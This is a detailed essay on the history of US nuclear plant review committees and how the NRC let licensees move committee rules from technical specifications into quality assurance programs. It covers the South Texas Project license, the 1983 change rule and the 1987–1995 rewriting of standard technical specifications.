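# Moving Nuclear Review Committee Rules from Technical Specifications into Quality Assurance Programs

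## The review committees and the documents that bind them

Nuclear power plants in the United States typically have two committees that review safety questions, such as whether a proposed change to a cooling system is acceptable or why a reactor shut down unexpectedly. The onsite review committee, made up of plant managers and specialists, reviews procedures, modifications and events and advises the plant manager. The offsite review committee is more independent and usually reports to senior company management. It reviews the plant's safety decisions and oversees audits. Such committees still exist. Holtec International, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes the Nuclear Safety Review Board there as "an independent, high-level oversight body".

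For years, the rules for these committees (who sits on them, how many must attend, how often they meet, and what they must review) were in each plant's operating license. The company holding the license (the licensee) could change them only with the approval of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates reactors. In the 1990s, the NRC let licensees move the rules into their quality assurance programs, which are company documents that the NRC accepts but that licensees can change with less oversight. Such a move, usually called relocation, can make a rule easier to update but also easier to weaken. AI developers, who write and revise their own safety frameworks, face a similar trade-off.

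### The committees at the South Texas Project

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, illustrates how detailed the license rules once were. The rules were in its technical specifications, the operating limits and rules that form part of a plant's license. Most technical specifications cover equipment and physical limits, such as reactor pressure or the number of pumps that must be available. Section 6 of the NRC's *Technical Specifications South Texas Project, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (1989), however, contains the "administrative controls", which cover organization, procedures, records, reporting, and review and audit.

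The onsite committee at South Texas was the Plant Operations Review Committee. The license listed its six members by job title: the plant superintendent and the managers of technical services, plant operations, plant engineering, maintenance and quality engineering. The plant manager could choose any member except the quality engineering manager as chair. The committee had to meet at least once a month. A quorum was the chair, or a designated alternate, plus three other members. Alternates could fill empty seats, but no more than two could vote at a time, so at least half of a minimum quorum had to be regular members.

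This committee reviewed sixteen kinds of business, including safety-related administrative procedures, proposed changes to the license, accidental releases of radioactive material, the security and emergency plans, and every event the licensee had to report to the NRC. Much of the rest arose from 10 CFR 50.59, an NRC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. As the NRC (1999) summarized it, a licensee may change its plant or procedures, or run tests, without prior approval unless doing so involves the technical specifications or an "unreviewed safety question". In the 1990s this term covered changes that might make an accident more likely or more harmful than the plant's safety analysis had assumed, create a new kind of accident, or reduce a margin of safety.

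The licensee decides whether a change meets this test. The NRC (1997) described the rule as a threshold for its own approval rather than a test of whether the change is safe. At South Texas, the onsite committee had to state in writing whether each proposed change raised an unreviewed safety question. Its members were therefore checking decisions that the NRC would often learn of only afterwards, which is the main reason the committee's membership and quorum mattered outside the company.

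The committee could only recommend approval or disapproval, in writing, and the plant manager decided. If the two disagreed, the committee had to notify the company's Group Vice President-Nuclear and the offsite board in writing within 24 hours, but the plant manager could still go ahead.

That offsite board was the Nuclear Safety Review Board. The license named five posts on it, all held by company executives: the board's own general manager, who chaired it; the vice president for nuclear plant operations; and the general managers for project management, nuclear assurance and operations support. The Group Vice President-Nuclear, to whom the board reported, could appoint others. "Independent" here means independent of the people who run the plant day to day, not of the company. But one of the five named members was responsible for plant operations. A valid meeting needed the chair and a majority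 of members, and no more than a minority of the quorum could have line responsibility for operating the unit, which kept the people whose decisions were under review from making up most of the quorum.

The board met at least quarterly in a unit's first year after fuel loading and at least every six months after that. It covered thirteen fields, from metallurgy to plant security, and its chair could bring in consultants. It looked at some of the same subjects as the onsite committee, but less directly. It checked the safety evaluations behind changes made under 50.59, reviewed violations and reportable events, and read the onsite committee's minutes. Its own minutes had to reach the Group Vice President within 14 days of a meeting.

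The board also oversaw audits, which other people carried out. Auditors had to examine the correction of equipment and operating deficiencies every 6 months, license compliance and the whole staff's training and performance every 12 months, and the work that the quality assurance program required every 24 months. The licensee had to use an outside consultant for the fire protection audit at least every third year. This was the only review or audit rule that required someone from outside the company to take part.

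Both the onsite committee and the offsite board had a role if the reactor exceeded a safety limit. The licensee had to telephone the NRC within an hour and tell the Group Vice President and the offsite board within 24 hours. Its staff then wrote a report on the causes, the effects and the corrective action, and the onsite committee reviewed it. The NRC, the board and the Group Vice President had to receive the report within 14 days of the violation, and the unit could not restart until the NRC authorized it.

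Rules this specific go out of date quickly, because if the company abolished or merged one of the six managers' jobs, the license no longer matched the organization, and only a license amendment could fix that. By February 1992 the NRC had approved a different version of the onsite committee rule at South Texas, which no longer listed job titles. Instead, the plant manager appointed six senior people at manager level, one each from engineering, operations, chemistry, health physics (radiation protection), quality assurance and maintenance. The monthly meeting, the quorum and the limit on alternates did not change. The footer of the page containing the rule lists three amendments to the Unit 1 license and two to the Unit 2 license, but the page also contains a training rule, so some of the amendments may not have concerned the committee.

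This rewrite let the company reorganize without amending the license again, and it arguably improved the committee by guaranteeing seats for chemistry and health physics. The rule stayed in the license throughout. Some of the inflexibility that licensees complained of therefore came from how the NRC and the companies had drafted the rules, and better drafting could fix it without relocation.

### The independent safety engineering group

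South Texas had a third review body, an independent safety engineering group, which grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. After a reactor at that Pennsylvania plant partially melted down in March 1979, the NRC wrote an action plan of lessons for the whole industry. Item I.B.1.2 of the plan called for the group, and the NRC's *13.4 Operational Review* (1981) set out the details. That document is a chapter of the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to judge license applications. Because the chapter guided the review of new applications, only some plants had the group.

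The 1981 chapter called for at least five full-time engineers with no other duties. They were to work at the plant but report to a senior corporate official outside the chain of command for power production. They were to study the plant's own operating record, NRC notices and experience at other plants for ways to improve safety. They were also to watch operations and maintenance, verify independently that people were doing the work correctly, and give management a summary at least monthly.

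Committee members had other jobs and mostly reviewed what the staff gave them, whereas the engineers in the group were on site full time and could look for problems themselves. At South Texas, each engineer needed a degree in engineering or a related science and two years of professional experience, including at least one year in the nuclear field. The engineers sent their recommendations to the manager of the offsite board and had no authority to sign off on work.

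In March 1982, according to NRC correspondence, an official in the NRC's Region V office asked headquarters to add a requirement to the technical specifications of San Onofre Unit 2 in California that the group document how it performed its duties. Without records, an inspector would have had trouble telling whether the group was active. The South Texas specifications contain a rule of this kind, which required the group to keep records of its activities and forward them every month.

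### Where a committee rule can stand

The committee rules were in the license because of a statute and a regulation. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act requires an applicant for a reactor license to supply technical specifications, which become part of the license. The NRC regulation on their contents, 10 CFR 50.36, calls in paragraph (c)(5) for administrative controls, meaning the provisions on organization and management, procedures, recordkeeping, review and audit, and reporting that are necessary to ensure safe operation. It does not prescribe a committee, a quorum or a meeting interval. NRC staff supplied those details in practice. In November 1975, the NRC's *Section 13.4 Review and Audit* gave reviewers a model finding for approving an applicant's review program. The finding stated that the program's "major features" would go into the administrative controls.

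Quality assurance has a separate legal basis, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which requires every licensee to have a documented program for controlling and checking work that affects safety, from design and purchasing to testing and audits. Appendix B does not prescribe a review committee or a particular organizational structure. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the structure "may take various forms" as long as the people with quality assurance duties have enough authority and organizational freedom, and direct access to the necessary levels of management.

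The two legal bases for the committee rules overlap, and NRC staff did not always separate them. The NRC's *13.4 Operational Review* (1996), a draft revision of the 1981 chapter, identifies Appendix B as the regulatory basis for requiring reviews and audits. It also adds 50.36(c)(5) as a criterion because that rule puts administrative controls in the technical specifications. On this reading, the committee rules could belong in either the license or the quality assurance program, and a rule removed from one could still have a legal basis in the other.

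A licensee's quality assurance program is a fairly short document. One operator's *Quality Assurance Program Manual*, which covers a fleet of plants, runs to 41 pages in its 28th revision and includes a table of the NRC guides that the company has committed to follow. The NRC reviews the description of the program before it issues an operating license. The much larger safety analysis report describes the whole plant and analyzes how it would behave in accidents. The company's internal procedures rank below both documents and contain the working instructions for the staff.

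NRC staff began planning to move administrative controls out of licenses and into these other documents. The NRC's letter *Content of Standard Technical Specifications, Section 5.0, Administrative Controls* (1993) asked industry groups to name the document that would receive each rule and the process that would control later changes to it. The table lists the main options as they stood in the 1990s.

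| Document | Who may change it | Notice | What a breach violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | The NRC, by license amendment, usually at the licensee's request | Public notice and an opportunity to request a hearing | The license itself |
| Quality assurance program | The licensee alone, unless the change reduces a commitment; then the NRC must approve first | Report to the NRC; no public notice or hearing | 10 CFR 50.54(a), which obliges the licensee to carry out the program, and in many cases Appendix B |
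| Safety analysis report | The licensee alone, unless the change involves the technical specifications or an unreviewed safety question | Report to the NRC afterwards; no public notice or hearing unless the license must change | 10 CFR 50.59, if the licensee departs from the report without the required evaluation |
| Internal procedure | The licensee, through its own approval process; 50.59 also applies if the safety analysis report describes the procedure | None outside the company | Company rules, and also the license or Appendix B where either obliges staff to follow the procedure |

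The first two rows differ more in how the rule can change than in how it is enforced. A licensee that held a board meeting without a quorum would be breaking a binding requirement in either case, and the NRC said in its 1993 letter that it expected relocation would not make enforcement less effective. A license amendment always involves the NRC and gives the public a chance to object. Under the quality assurance program, the licensee first decides whether its own change is a reduction, and that decision determines whether it needs the NRC's prior approval.

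Licensees do sometimes conclude that a change reduces their commitments. In April 2024 the company that operates South Texas asked the NRC to approve a new definition of "condition adverse to quality", the term for a defect or failure that the company must correct. The letter, STPNOC's *Operations Quality Assurance Plan Condition Adverse to Quality Definition Change* (2024), classifies the change as a reduction in commitment. So the test has some effect, at least when a company applies it candidly.

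### What ANSI N18.7 asks of independent review

If a committee rule leaves the license, the licensee may still be committed to a similar rule in ANSI N18.7, an industry standard on administrative controls and quality assurance for operating plants. The standard's history explains some of the overlap between the license and the quality assurance program. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), work on the first edition began in 1969, before formal quality assurance requirements for plant operation existed. At that time, technical specifications already contained many provisions that people later considered quality assurance. The first edition appeared in 1972, and the second, in 1976, merged the standard's administrative rules with general quality assurance requirements.

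Like other American National Standards, N18.7 is voluntary. It binds a licensee that has committed to it, normally through Regulatory Guide 1.33, in which the NRC describes one acceptable way for an operating plant to comply with Appendix B. The second revision of that guide, *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978), endorses the 1976 edition of the standard and makes some of its provisions stricter. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidelines. The NRC decided that most of the guidelines on review by the onsite organization were important enough to count as requirements.

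The standard has two levels of review. Section 4.4 covers review by the plant's own staff. The NRC's 1975 guidance on the earlier edition allowed qualified staff to do this as members of a review group or as part of their individual jobs, so a licensee could meet the guidance without a standing onsite committee. Section 4.3 covers independent review by people outside the plant's operating organization. The 1975 guidance also called for a commitment from the licensee to conduct independent reviews and audits under a written charter. The 1981 chapter added qualifications for the reviewers, taken from a separate standard on the selection and training of plant personnel.

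Under Section 4.5, the frequency of audits should match the safety importance of the activity, and auditors must cover all safety-related functions within two years. Regulatory Guide 1.33 sets shorter intervals for three subjects: 6 months for the correction of deficiencies, 12 months for license compliance, and 12 months for staff performance and training. The South Texas license had the same three intervals. For a licensee already committed to the guide, deleting them from the license would remove a duplicate, and the obligation would remain as long as the commitment was unchanged.

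The American Nuclear Society revised the 1976 standard in 1982, after Three Mile Island, and again in 1988, 1994 and 2006, but the NRC did not update its guide to endorse any of those versions. Plants kept using the 1976 edition, and many utilities obtained changes to their licenses or quality assurance programs so that they could meet parts of the guide in other ways.

N18.7 calls for independent review of changes to the technical specifications and safety-related license amendments before they take effect. In Regulatory Guide 1.33, the NRC moved that review earlier, to before the licensee submits the proposal. The South Texas license gave both committees this duty, so they would have had to review any proposal to remove their own rules from the license first. Neither committee's list of subjects mentions changes to the operational quality assurance program, so once the rules were there,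 a later change to them would not have needed either committee's review just because it changed that program.

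## The 1983 rule on changing quality assurance programs

Neither committee had to review changes to the quality assurance program as such, so the main outside check on those changes was 10 CFR 50.54(a), which the NRC adopted on January 10, 1983. Travers (1998), in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute*, a paper from the NRC's senior staff official to its commissioners, noted that licensees had relied on the change controls in 50.54(a) when they moved their committee rules into the quality assurance program. Before 1983, the same move would have left a committee rule with very little protection, because a licensee could have rewritten it without telling the NRC.

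### Why the NRC adopted it

In a quarterly list of rulemakings completed just before the rule came out, the NRC (1983) wrote that no regulation required licensees to report changes to an accepted program, and that some had changed their programs without informing the agency. Travers wrote that these changes had made some programs unacceptable. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, later wanted to loosen the rule, but according to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999), it acknowledged that the agency had acted because some changed programs no longer conformed to NRC regulations. These explanations include no plant names or descriptions of specific changes, so it is hard to judge how many programs became unacceptable, or how serious their problems were.

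NRC staff were also trying to strengthen quality assurance more generally after Three Mile Island and the discovery of deficiencies at plants under construction. In June 1981, the commissioners voted to publish a proposed rule for 60 days of public comment (Chilk, 1981, *Staff Requirements*). The proposal was mainly about reporting. A licensee would write an evaluation of each change to its program. If the change would "change or affect" existing controls over safety-related work, the licensee would send the evaluation to the NRC within 30 days of making the change. The NRC would therefore have learned of a weaker program only after the licensee had put it into effect.

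Utilities and engineering firms sent comments that September, and most were critical. Nichols (1981), in *Proposed Rule Change To 10CFR Part 50*, wrote for South Carolina Electric & Gas that the proposal seemed to assume companies would adopt programs that violated Appendix B, or were not professional enough to avoid doing so. Nichols denied this, and added that NRC inspectors already received controlled copies of the program and most of its procedures. A law firm representing four other utilities told the NRC that the reports would duplicate the annual updates already required for licensees' safety analysis reports.

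The complaint about duplication had some merit, since the annual updates would eventually have shown many of the changes. But an update can arrive months after a change, and a controlled copy reveals a change only if an inspector compares it with the previous version.

The critics' objections to the wording were stronger. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, thought that "change or affect" would cover everything except the most minor editorial corrections. It suggested that licensees send the NRC every revision with a justification, so that nobody would have to decide subjectively which ones to report. Public Service Indiana, which was building the Marble Hill plant, wanted to limit the rule to changes that might compromise the independence of the quality assurance organization or degrade the program's controls. The company pointed out that its manual already committed it to submit substantial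 changes to the NRC before making them.

The final rule was closer to Public Service Indiana's suggestion and existing practice than to the proposal. It required a licensee to get NRC approval before reducing a commitment, but let it report all other changes with its periodic updates. This made the rule stricter than the proposal for reductions, the changes that mattered most, and more lenient for the rest. An internal NRC committee that reviewed new requirements thought the final rule potentially beneficial, although nobody had quantified its safety benefit.

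### How the rule works

Changes under the rule start from the program description that the NRC has already accepted. Some licensees had changed their programs without reporting it, so the NRC first needed to know what those programs now contained. The engineering firm Black & Veatch noted in a June 1983 letter to the NRC that the new rule required each licensee to describe its current program.

A licensee that wants to change the description compares the new text with the old. Under the original wording, as quoted by the NRC, the licensee may make the change if it "does not reduce the commitments in the program description" that the agency previously accepted. The comparison covers the description, not every internal procedure beneath it. Several companies had worried in 1981 that the proposal would cover those procedures too. Procedures must still fulfill the description, so a company cannot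 use one to cancel a commitment.

If the licensee concludes that a change does not reduce any commitment, it makes the change without prior NRC approval and reports it afterwards. The NRC can challenge the decision once it sees the report or inspects the plant.

If a change reduces a commitment, the licensee must send the NRC the affected pages and a letter that identifies the change, gives the reason for it, and explains why the revised program would still satisfy Appendix B. The licensee then waits for the change to be accepted. Under paragraph (a)(4)(iv) of the current rule, that happens when the NRC sends a letter accepting it or 60 days after the licensee submitted it, whichever comes first. A license amendment is not accepted by default, so the old requirement stays in force until the NRC acts.

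The NRC's rule for companies with approved quality assurance programs for packages that carry radioactive material, 10 CFR 71.106, also uses the test of whether a change would "reduce commitments". In the version that FindLaw reproduces, the company must explain any change that would do so and cannot make it until the NRC approves.

### A worked example: from two meetings a year to one

Suppose an offsite committee must meet at least every six months, as the South Texas board had to after a unit's first year, and the licensee wants it to meet once a year instead.

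If the interval is in the technical specifications, the licensee must apply for a license amendment to change it. The procedure for amendments also changed in 1983. The NRC's *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983), a letter to all reactor licensees, announced criteria for deciding whether an amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". Under these criteria, in 10 CFR 50.92, the licensee analyzes whether the amendment would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. A licensee changing only a committee's meeting schedule would almost certainly answer no to all three, since the schedule does not alter any equipment or operating limit.

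The NRC then publishes a notice, normally allows 30 days for comment, and consults the state where the plant is located. People whose interests the amendment could affect may request a hearing, but the NRC can issue the amendment before any hearing if it finds no significant hazards consideration. NRC staff still have to review the proposal and decide that yearly meetings are acceptable. Until the NRC issues the amendment, the licensee violates its license if the committee skips its second meeting.

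If the interval is in the quality assurance program, going from two meetings a year to one is a reduction on any ordinary reading, and the NRC seems to have treated similar changes that way. The Nuclear Energy Institute listed changes it considered minor that had still needed prior approval, including changes in how often licensees performed audits and reviews. The licensee would therefore submit the new page and argue that a yearly meeting still provides adequate review. It might, for example, propose a longer meeting or point out that the members review urgent matters between meetings. It could switch to yearly meetings once the NRC accepted the change or the 60 days ran out.

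NRC staff examine the merits of the change in both cases, so relocation would not let this company drop the second meeting on its own authority. The company would avoid public notice, consultation with the state and a possible hearing, and it would gain a deadline. Someone living near the plant could still learn of the change from the NRC's public files but would have no formal opportunity to contest it.

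Meeting more often is simpler. If the minimum is one meeting every six months, the committee can meet quarterly without approval, whether that minimum is in the technical specifications or the quality assurance program. The licensee could also write quarterly meetings into its quality assurance program and report the change later. But it might then need approval to return to six months, because quarterly meetings could by then count as the accepted commitment. For that reason, a cautious licensee may prefer to hold the extra meetings without adding them to the program.

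### Why a reduction is hard to identify

Meeting intervals are easy to compare because they are numbers. Suppose instead that the licensee halves the number of meetings but assigns two full-time engineers to send the committee a written review every month. This weakens the commitment to meet but may strengthen oversight as a whole. The rule's wording suggests that the change is a reduction, since it refers to commitments and not to results. But the NRC had said the rule was meant to ensure that later changes did not reduce the "effectiveness" of accepted programs, and on that reading the licensee might reasonably make the change without prior NRC approval.

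It is also unclear what the licensee should compare its change with. The rule refers to the description that the NRC accepted, but Travers wrote that licensees had been comparing their changes with Appendix B, as explained in NRC guides, endorsed industry standards and the Standard Review Plan. The results of the two comparisons differ if a licensee has promised more than the guidance calls for. For example, if its program requires four meetings a year and the guidance only two, cutting to two reduces an accepted commitment but still meets the guidance.

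The NRC acknowledged that adopting a newer industry standard might count as a reduction, depending on how it differed from the old standard, even if the agency had already approved the newer version. A company that reorganized could have the same problem if its program described the old organization. The job titles that caused trouble in the South Texas license could therefore cause trouble again in a quality assurance program, although the licensee would not need a license amendment to change them.

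According to Travers, NRC staff let licensees make safety upgrades, typographical corrections, and administrative improvements and clarifications on their own. The last category is vague. A company might consider a switch to yearly meetings an administrative improvement because it saves executives' time, even though it makes review less frequent. Licensees also couldn't learn much from earlier decisions, because before 1997 the NRC's approval letters did not explain why the agency had accepted a change. Disagreements over the last category led the industry to petition for a different test in 1995, and in 1999 the NRC listed several kinds of change that licensees could make without asking.

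A licensee that is unsure can submit the change and wait, which takes time and some staff work. If it wrongly decides that the change reduces nothing, it violates 50.54(a), but the weaker rule may be in effect for months before anyone at the NRC notices.

### The test for security and emergency plans

The NRC used a different test for security and emergency plans. Under 50.54(p) and (q), a licensee could change either plan without prior approval if the change did not decrease the plan's effectiveness. This test sounds more sensible because it concerns how well the plan works and lets a licensee replace one good method with another. It would suit the licensee that replaced meetings with monthly written reviews.

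An effectiveness test also gives a licensee more room to justify a change it wants for other reasons. A licensee moving to yearly meetings could argue that one well-prepared meeting is as effective as two routine ones, conclude that effectiveness has not decreased, and proceed without approval. Under the commitment test, the licensee could make the same argument in its letter to the NRC, and it might persuade the agency, but the licensee would still need approval.

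The effectiveness test was not easy to apply either. *Evaluation of Licensees' 10 CFR 50.54(p) Reports* (Thomas, 1983) shows that NRC staff had to ask the agency's lawyers how to handle licensees' reports of changes to their security plans. The NRC later considered the test for quality assurance programs but rejected it. Travers expected the test to cause problems similar to those of the commitment test, and thought the staff would have to write new guidance on which changes needed review.

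The effect of quality assurance on safety is also hard to measure. Travers wrote that neither the industry nor the NRC had determined how much individual quality assurance controls contributed to a plant's margin of safety, although qualitative assessments suggested that the contribution was positive. For a rule about a quorum or a meeting interval, an inspector applying the commitment test can at least compare the old number with the new one, whereas an effectiveness test would require a judgment that nobody had the data to support.

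## The rewriting of the standard technical specifications, 1987 to 1995

The 1983 rule gave the NRC more control over quality assurance programs, and the agency was also looking for ways to shorten technical specifications. Many licensees had based theirs on standard technical specifications, the model texts the NRC publishes for the main reactor designs. Between 1987 and 1995, the NRC rewrote these models and adopted criteria for deciding which operating limits belonged in a license. It also removed the review committee rules from the models, although it had not written the criteria with committees in mind.

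### How the specifications grew

The regulation on technical specifications, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from December 1968. Its drafters emphasized preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, and expected the specifications to cover mainly the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside a plant. In the Federal Register (1995), the NRC wrote that licenses had since come to include essentially all of its other requirements for operating a reactor. It blamed this partly on a lack of clear criteria for what belonged in them. Because a licensee needs NRC approval to change any technical specification, applications for amendments had increased several-fold since 1969.

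The NRC considered this a safety problem as well as an expense. It wrote that the volume of material had distracted its staff and licensees from the most important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". One commenter pointed out that the NRC and the industry both claimed they could quantify nuclear risk, and suggested that an effect they could not quantify might not exist. The NRC acknowledged the gaps in its knowledge but said they would not stop it from improving its regulations. Its reply gave no example of a safety problem caused by overlong specifications.

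It is easy to see how rules on equipment could reduce safety. Technical specifications require regular tests of safety equipment, and they can force operators to shut down a reactor if a component is out of service for too long. The NRC later reminded the industry that it had set up a task group in 1983 to find ways to keep the tests from reducing safety. It also expected the rewritten specifications to cause fewer unnecessary transients, which are disturbances in a reactor's power, pressure or temperature. A committee's quorum rule cannot cause a transient, so the safety case for removing committee rules depended on the time and attention that license amendments took from managers and NRC staff.

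The NRC's first proposed solution, in March 1982, would have divided the specifications into two tiers. The first tier would have stayed in the license. The second would have held "supplemental specifications," most of which licensees could have changed without prior approval, within set conditions. The NRC would have reviewed these changes much as it did those made under 50.59. The agency deferred the plan because it had trouble defining the two tiers and had more urgent licensing work. The committee rules might have fit in the second tier, and could then have left the license without becoming part of a company document.

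Two studies revived the idea in the autumn of 1985, one by an NRC task group and the other by a subcommittee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. Both called for criteria to define the scope of the specifications and for a complete rewrite of the standard models. Many requirements would move to the safety analysis report, operating procedures or the quality assurance plan. According to the NRC's summary, licensees could then change them without a license amendment or prior approval. This overstated their freedom to change the quality assurance plan, because the 1983 rule already required prior approval for any reduction in commitment.

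### The Trojan test and the four criteria

In February 1987, the NRC published an interim policy with three criteria for deciding which requirements should stay in the license. Its final policy of July 1993 added a fourth criterion. The final policy also adopted a general statement of purpose from a 1979 decision about the Trojan plant in Oregon by the Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, an NRC tribunal. In that decision, as the NRC quoted it, the board reserved technical specifications for matters where rigid conditions or limits on reactor operation are necessary to prevent an abnormal event "giving rise to an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

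The NRC itself called this test subjective. The four criteria are more specific, and a limit that meets any one of them should stay in the license:

1. It concerns instruments that detect a significant abnormal weakening of the reactor coolant pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water) and show it in the control room.
2. It concerns a process variable, design feature or operating restriction that the plant's accident analysis takes as a starting condition, for accidents that breach or threaten a barrier against the release of radioactive material. Limits on the reactor's pressure and temperature are an example.
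3. It concerns equipment on the "primary success path", meaning the equipment that the analysis relies on to limit the consequences of such an accident. Backup equipment does not count.
4. It concerns equipment that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how likely different accidents are, has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

The criteria apply to limiting conditions for operation. Under the NRC's definition, if a plant exceeds one of these limits, operators must shut it down or take other corrective action until it meets the limit again. Rules about a committee's membership or meeting schedule are not limits of this kind.

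In late 1987, groups representing the owners of each vendor's reactors told the NRC why each requirement in the standard specifications should be kept or could be removed. The NRC then concentrated on those the groups wanted to remove. In September 1992 it published the improved standard technical specifications in five volumes, NUREG-1430 to NUREG-1434, with one each for Babcock & Wilcox, Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants and one for each of two General Electric designs. In July 1995 the NRC added the four criteria to 10 CFR 50.36.

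Adoption was voluntary, and converting a whole set of specifications took a lot of work. In its 1993 policy, the NRC estimated the paperwork at about 4,000 hours per response. The NRC had believed in 1987 that only the complete package would improve safety, but by 1993 it had decided that licensees could benefit from adopting parts of it. Licensees could therefore ask to move their committee rules while keeping most of their old specifications, and several later did.

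### Whether licensees would still have to comply

Marvin Lewis, a Philadelphia resident, worried that licensees could change relocated limits without an amendment or any opportunity for the public to intervene. Brian Grimes (1994), an NRC division director, enclosed a copy of the 1993 policy with his reply. In the policy, the NRC counted 29 comments on the 1987 version: 23 from the industry, three from government agencies and three from members of the public. Twenty-five commenters generally supported the policy, three did not, and one was neutral.

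The three opponents mainly worried that moving requirements to other documents could make them "less enforceable" and weaken inspections. The NRC largely conceded the first point, replying that the other documents did not have the "direct enforceability" of technical specifications and that licensees could change them without its staff's prior approval. It considered this level of control appropriate to the safety importance of the relocated requirements. Most of them would come under the change rule of the document that received them. For those that fit no existing document, the staff would decide case by case whether they needed an enforceable control.

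The NRC also argued that licensees had become better at evaluating their own changes. It cited an industry guide to 50.59 evaluations that nearly all licensees had adopted since 1989. The agency did not agree with everything in the guide, but during inspections it had seen an overall improvement in the evaluations. This evidence did not cover how well licensees judged changes to their quality assurance programs, where most committee rules were going.

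A commenter on the 1995 rule raised the issue again, arguing that removing requirements could also make licensees pay less attention to safety. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that shorter, clearer specifications would make them pay more attention, and that it could still inspect plants and take enforcement action. But it said that it "requires compliance" with technical specifications, whereas it "expects adherence" to commitments in licensee-controlled documents.

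That distinction matters less for the committee rules than for a requirement moved into an ordinary company procedure, because 50.54(a) makes the quality assurance program binding. The three opponents therefore had a better case against relocation in general than against moving the committee rules into that program.

### The committee text from 1992 to 1995

The 1992 standard specifications kept a "Reviews and Audits" section (5.5), but it gave licensees much more choice than the South Texas license had. A licensee could assign independent reviews and audits to an organizational unit, a standing or ad hoc committee, or capable individuals. Nobody could review their own work. If one person did a review, someone had to decide whether specialists in other fields should review the matter too. The licensee had to specify the functions, responsibilities, qualifications and reporting duties under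 whatever arrangement it chose.

The section kept both onsite and offsite review, and the offsite reviewers had to assess how well the onsite reviews were working. It had headings for functions, responsibilities and records but none for quorums or meeting schedules.

Like the rewritten committee rule at South Texas, this text let a licensee reorganize without amending its license, as long as it kept to the arrangement it had described. The licensee would still have needed an amendment to replace a committee with individual reviewers or to stop reviewing one of the listed subjects. These changes could affect the quality of review much more than a new job title would, so the NRC had more reason to require approval for them.

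About a year later, NRC staff proposed deleting the section altogether. On October 25, 1993, after an August meeting, the NRC sent the owners' groups a marked-up copy of the administrative controls, section 5.0 of the new models. The staff had found grounds for keeping about half of the provisions. They kept a provision if safe operation depended on it and no other regulation covered it, or if regulations covered the subject only broadly and the details had to be in the specifications to ensure safe operation. Otherwise, technical specifications were not supposed to duplicate other requirements.

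The staff deleted all of section 5.5, including a passage on studying operating experience for ways to improve safety, work similar to that of the independent safety engineering groups. They also removed a section on training and the rules on who reviews and approves procedures. They kept the rules on lines of authority, overtime, staff qualifications and written procedures, as well as many technical programs and some reports.

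Two of the remaining provisions covered part of what the deleted section had required. The plant superintendent or a designee had to approve in advance any test or modification affecting nuclear safety, and quality assurance staff needed enough organizational freedom to be independent of operating pressures. But neither required a second group to examine the superintendent's decisions, which was the committees' main job.

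The markup was also incomplete. One surviving page still required changes to the manual for calculating radiation doses outside the plant to be accepted by the "review method of Specification 5.5.1", which the staff had deleted. The NRC acknowledged that it had not corrected cross-references. More importantly, the letter gave no specific reason for deleting the committee text. William Russell, the official who signed it, wrote that the staff were still preparing documents to explain why they were keeping some provisions and relocating others.

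That December, the NRC's *Modification of the Technical Specification Administrative Control Requirements* (1993) offered existing plants a smaller change of the same kind. Licensees could remove audits of the emergency and security plans from the duties their specifications assigned to the company's audit and review group, because other regulations already covered them sufficiently.

The October letter had asked the owners' groups where each provision relocated from the administrative controls would go. Christopher Grimes (1994), head of the NRC's Technical Specifications Branch, recorded their answer from a December 1993 meeting in *Summary of Owners Groups Meeting on the Improved Standard Technical Specifications*. They would discuss the change controls in 50.54 and 50.59 but would not specify locations, since these could vary from plant to plant. For the operating limits, by contrast,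 the same groups had justified their proposals one requirement at a time.

The NRC's guide for converting individual plants, attached to the meeting summary, addressed this gap by asking reviewers to list each relocated requirement, its new location and the change rule that now applied to it. This was a reasonable safeguard, but nobody would decide what happened to a committee rule until a licensee applied to move it.

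The revised standard specifications of 1995 followed the markup and had no section on reviews and audits, so they no longer included even a flexible model for a committee rule. A licensee that adopted them would normally base the rule in its quality assurance program on its old license text or on the industry standard, ANSI N18.7.

The NRC's *Efficient Adoption of Improved Standard Technical Specifications* (1996), also known as Administrative Letter 96-04, reported that questions about change controls had occasionally held up conversion reviews. Some licensees had moved other relocated requirements into plant procedures, which had weaker controls, and promised to apply 50.59 to later changes. That promise might have been the only reason 50.59 applied. The NRC wanted these requirements in the safety analysis report, in a manual that the report referred to, or in the "bases", the explanations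 that accompany technical specifications. It also accepted the quality assurance program and similar documents that had their own change rules.

### Whether 10 CFR 50.36 allowed the deletion

Paragraph (c)(5) of 50.36 lists "review and audit" among the subjects of administrative controls, so technical specifications with no section on them look odd.

NRC staff explained their reasoning most fully in a sample safety evaluation for the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan, which Dorman (1996) circulated to colleagues in *Administrative Letter (AL) 95-06, Relocation of Technical Specifications Administrative Controls*. The staff noted that 50.36 lists categories of specifications but does not prescribe the particular requirements in each. They read (c)(5), which covers provisions "necessary to assure" safe operation, as referring to information that was essential to safe operation and that other regulations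 did not already cover adequately.

The staff reasoned that Appendix B requires a quality assurance program, the licensee's program covers reviews and audits, and 50.54(a) controls changes to that program. They also considered whether a requirement was necessary to prevent an immediate threat to the public, as in the Trojan test. They concluded that the review and audit provisions could be removed from the license because (c)(5) did not specifically require them, they were not necessary to prevent an immediate threat, and the quality assurance program would contain them.

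This argument is persuasive for details such as quorums and meeting schedules, which 50.36 does not mention. If the quality assurance program contains the same rules, repeating them in the license adds paperwork, and any differences between the two versions could cause confusion.

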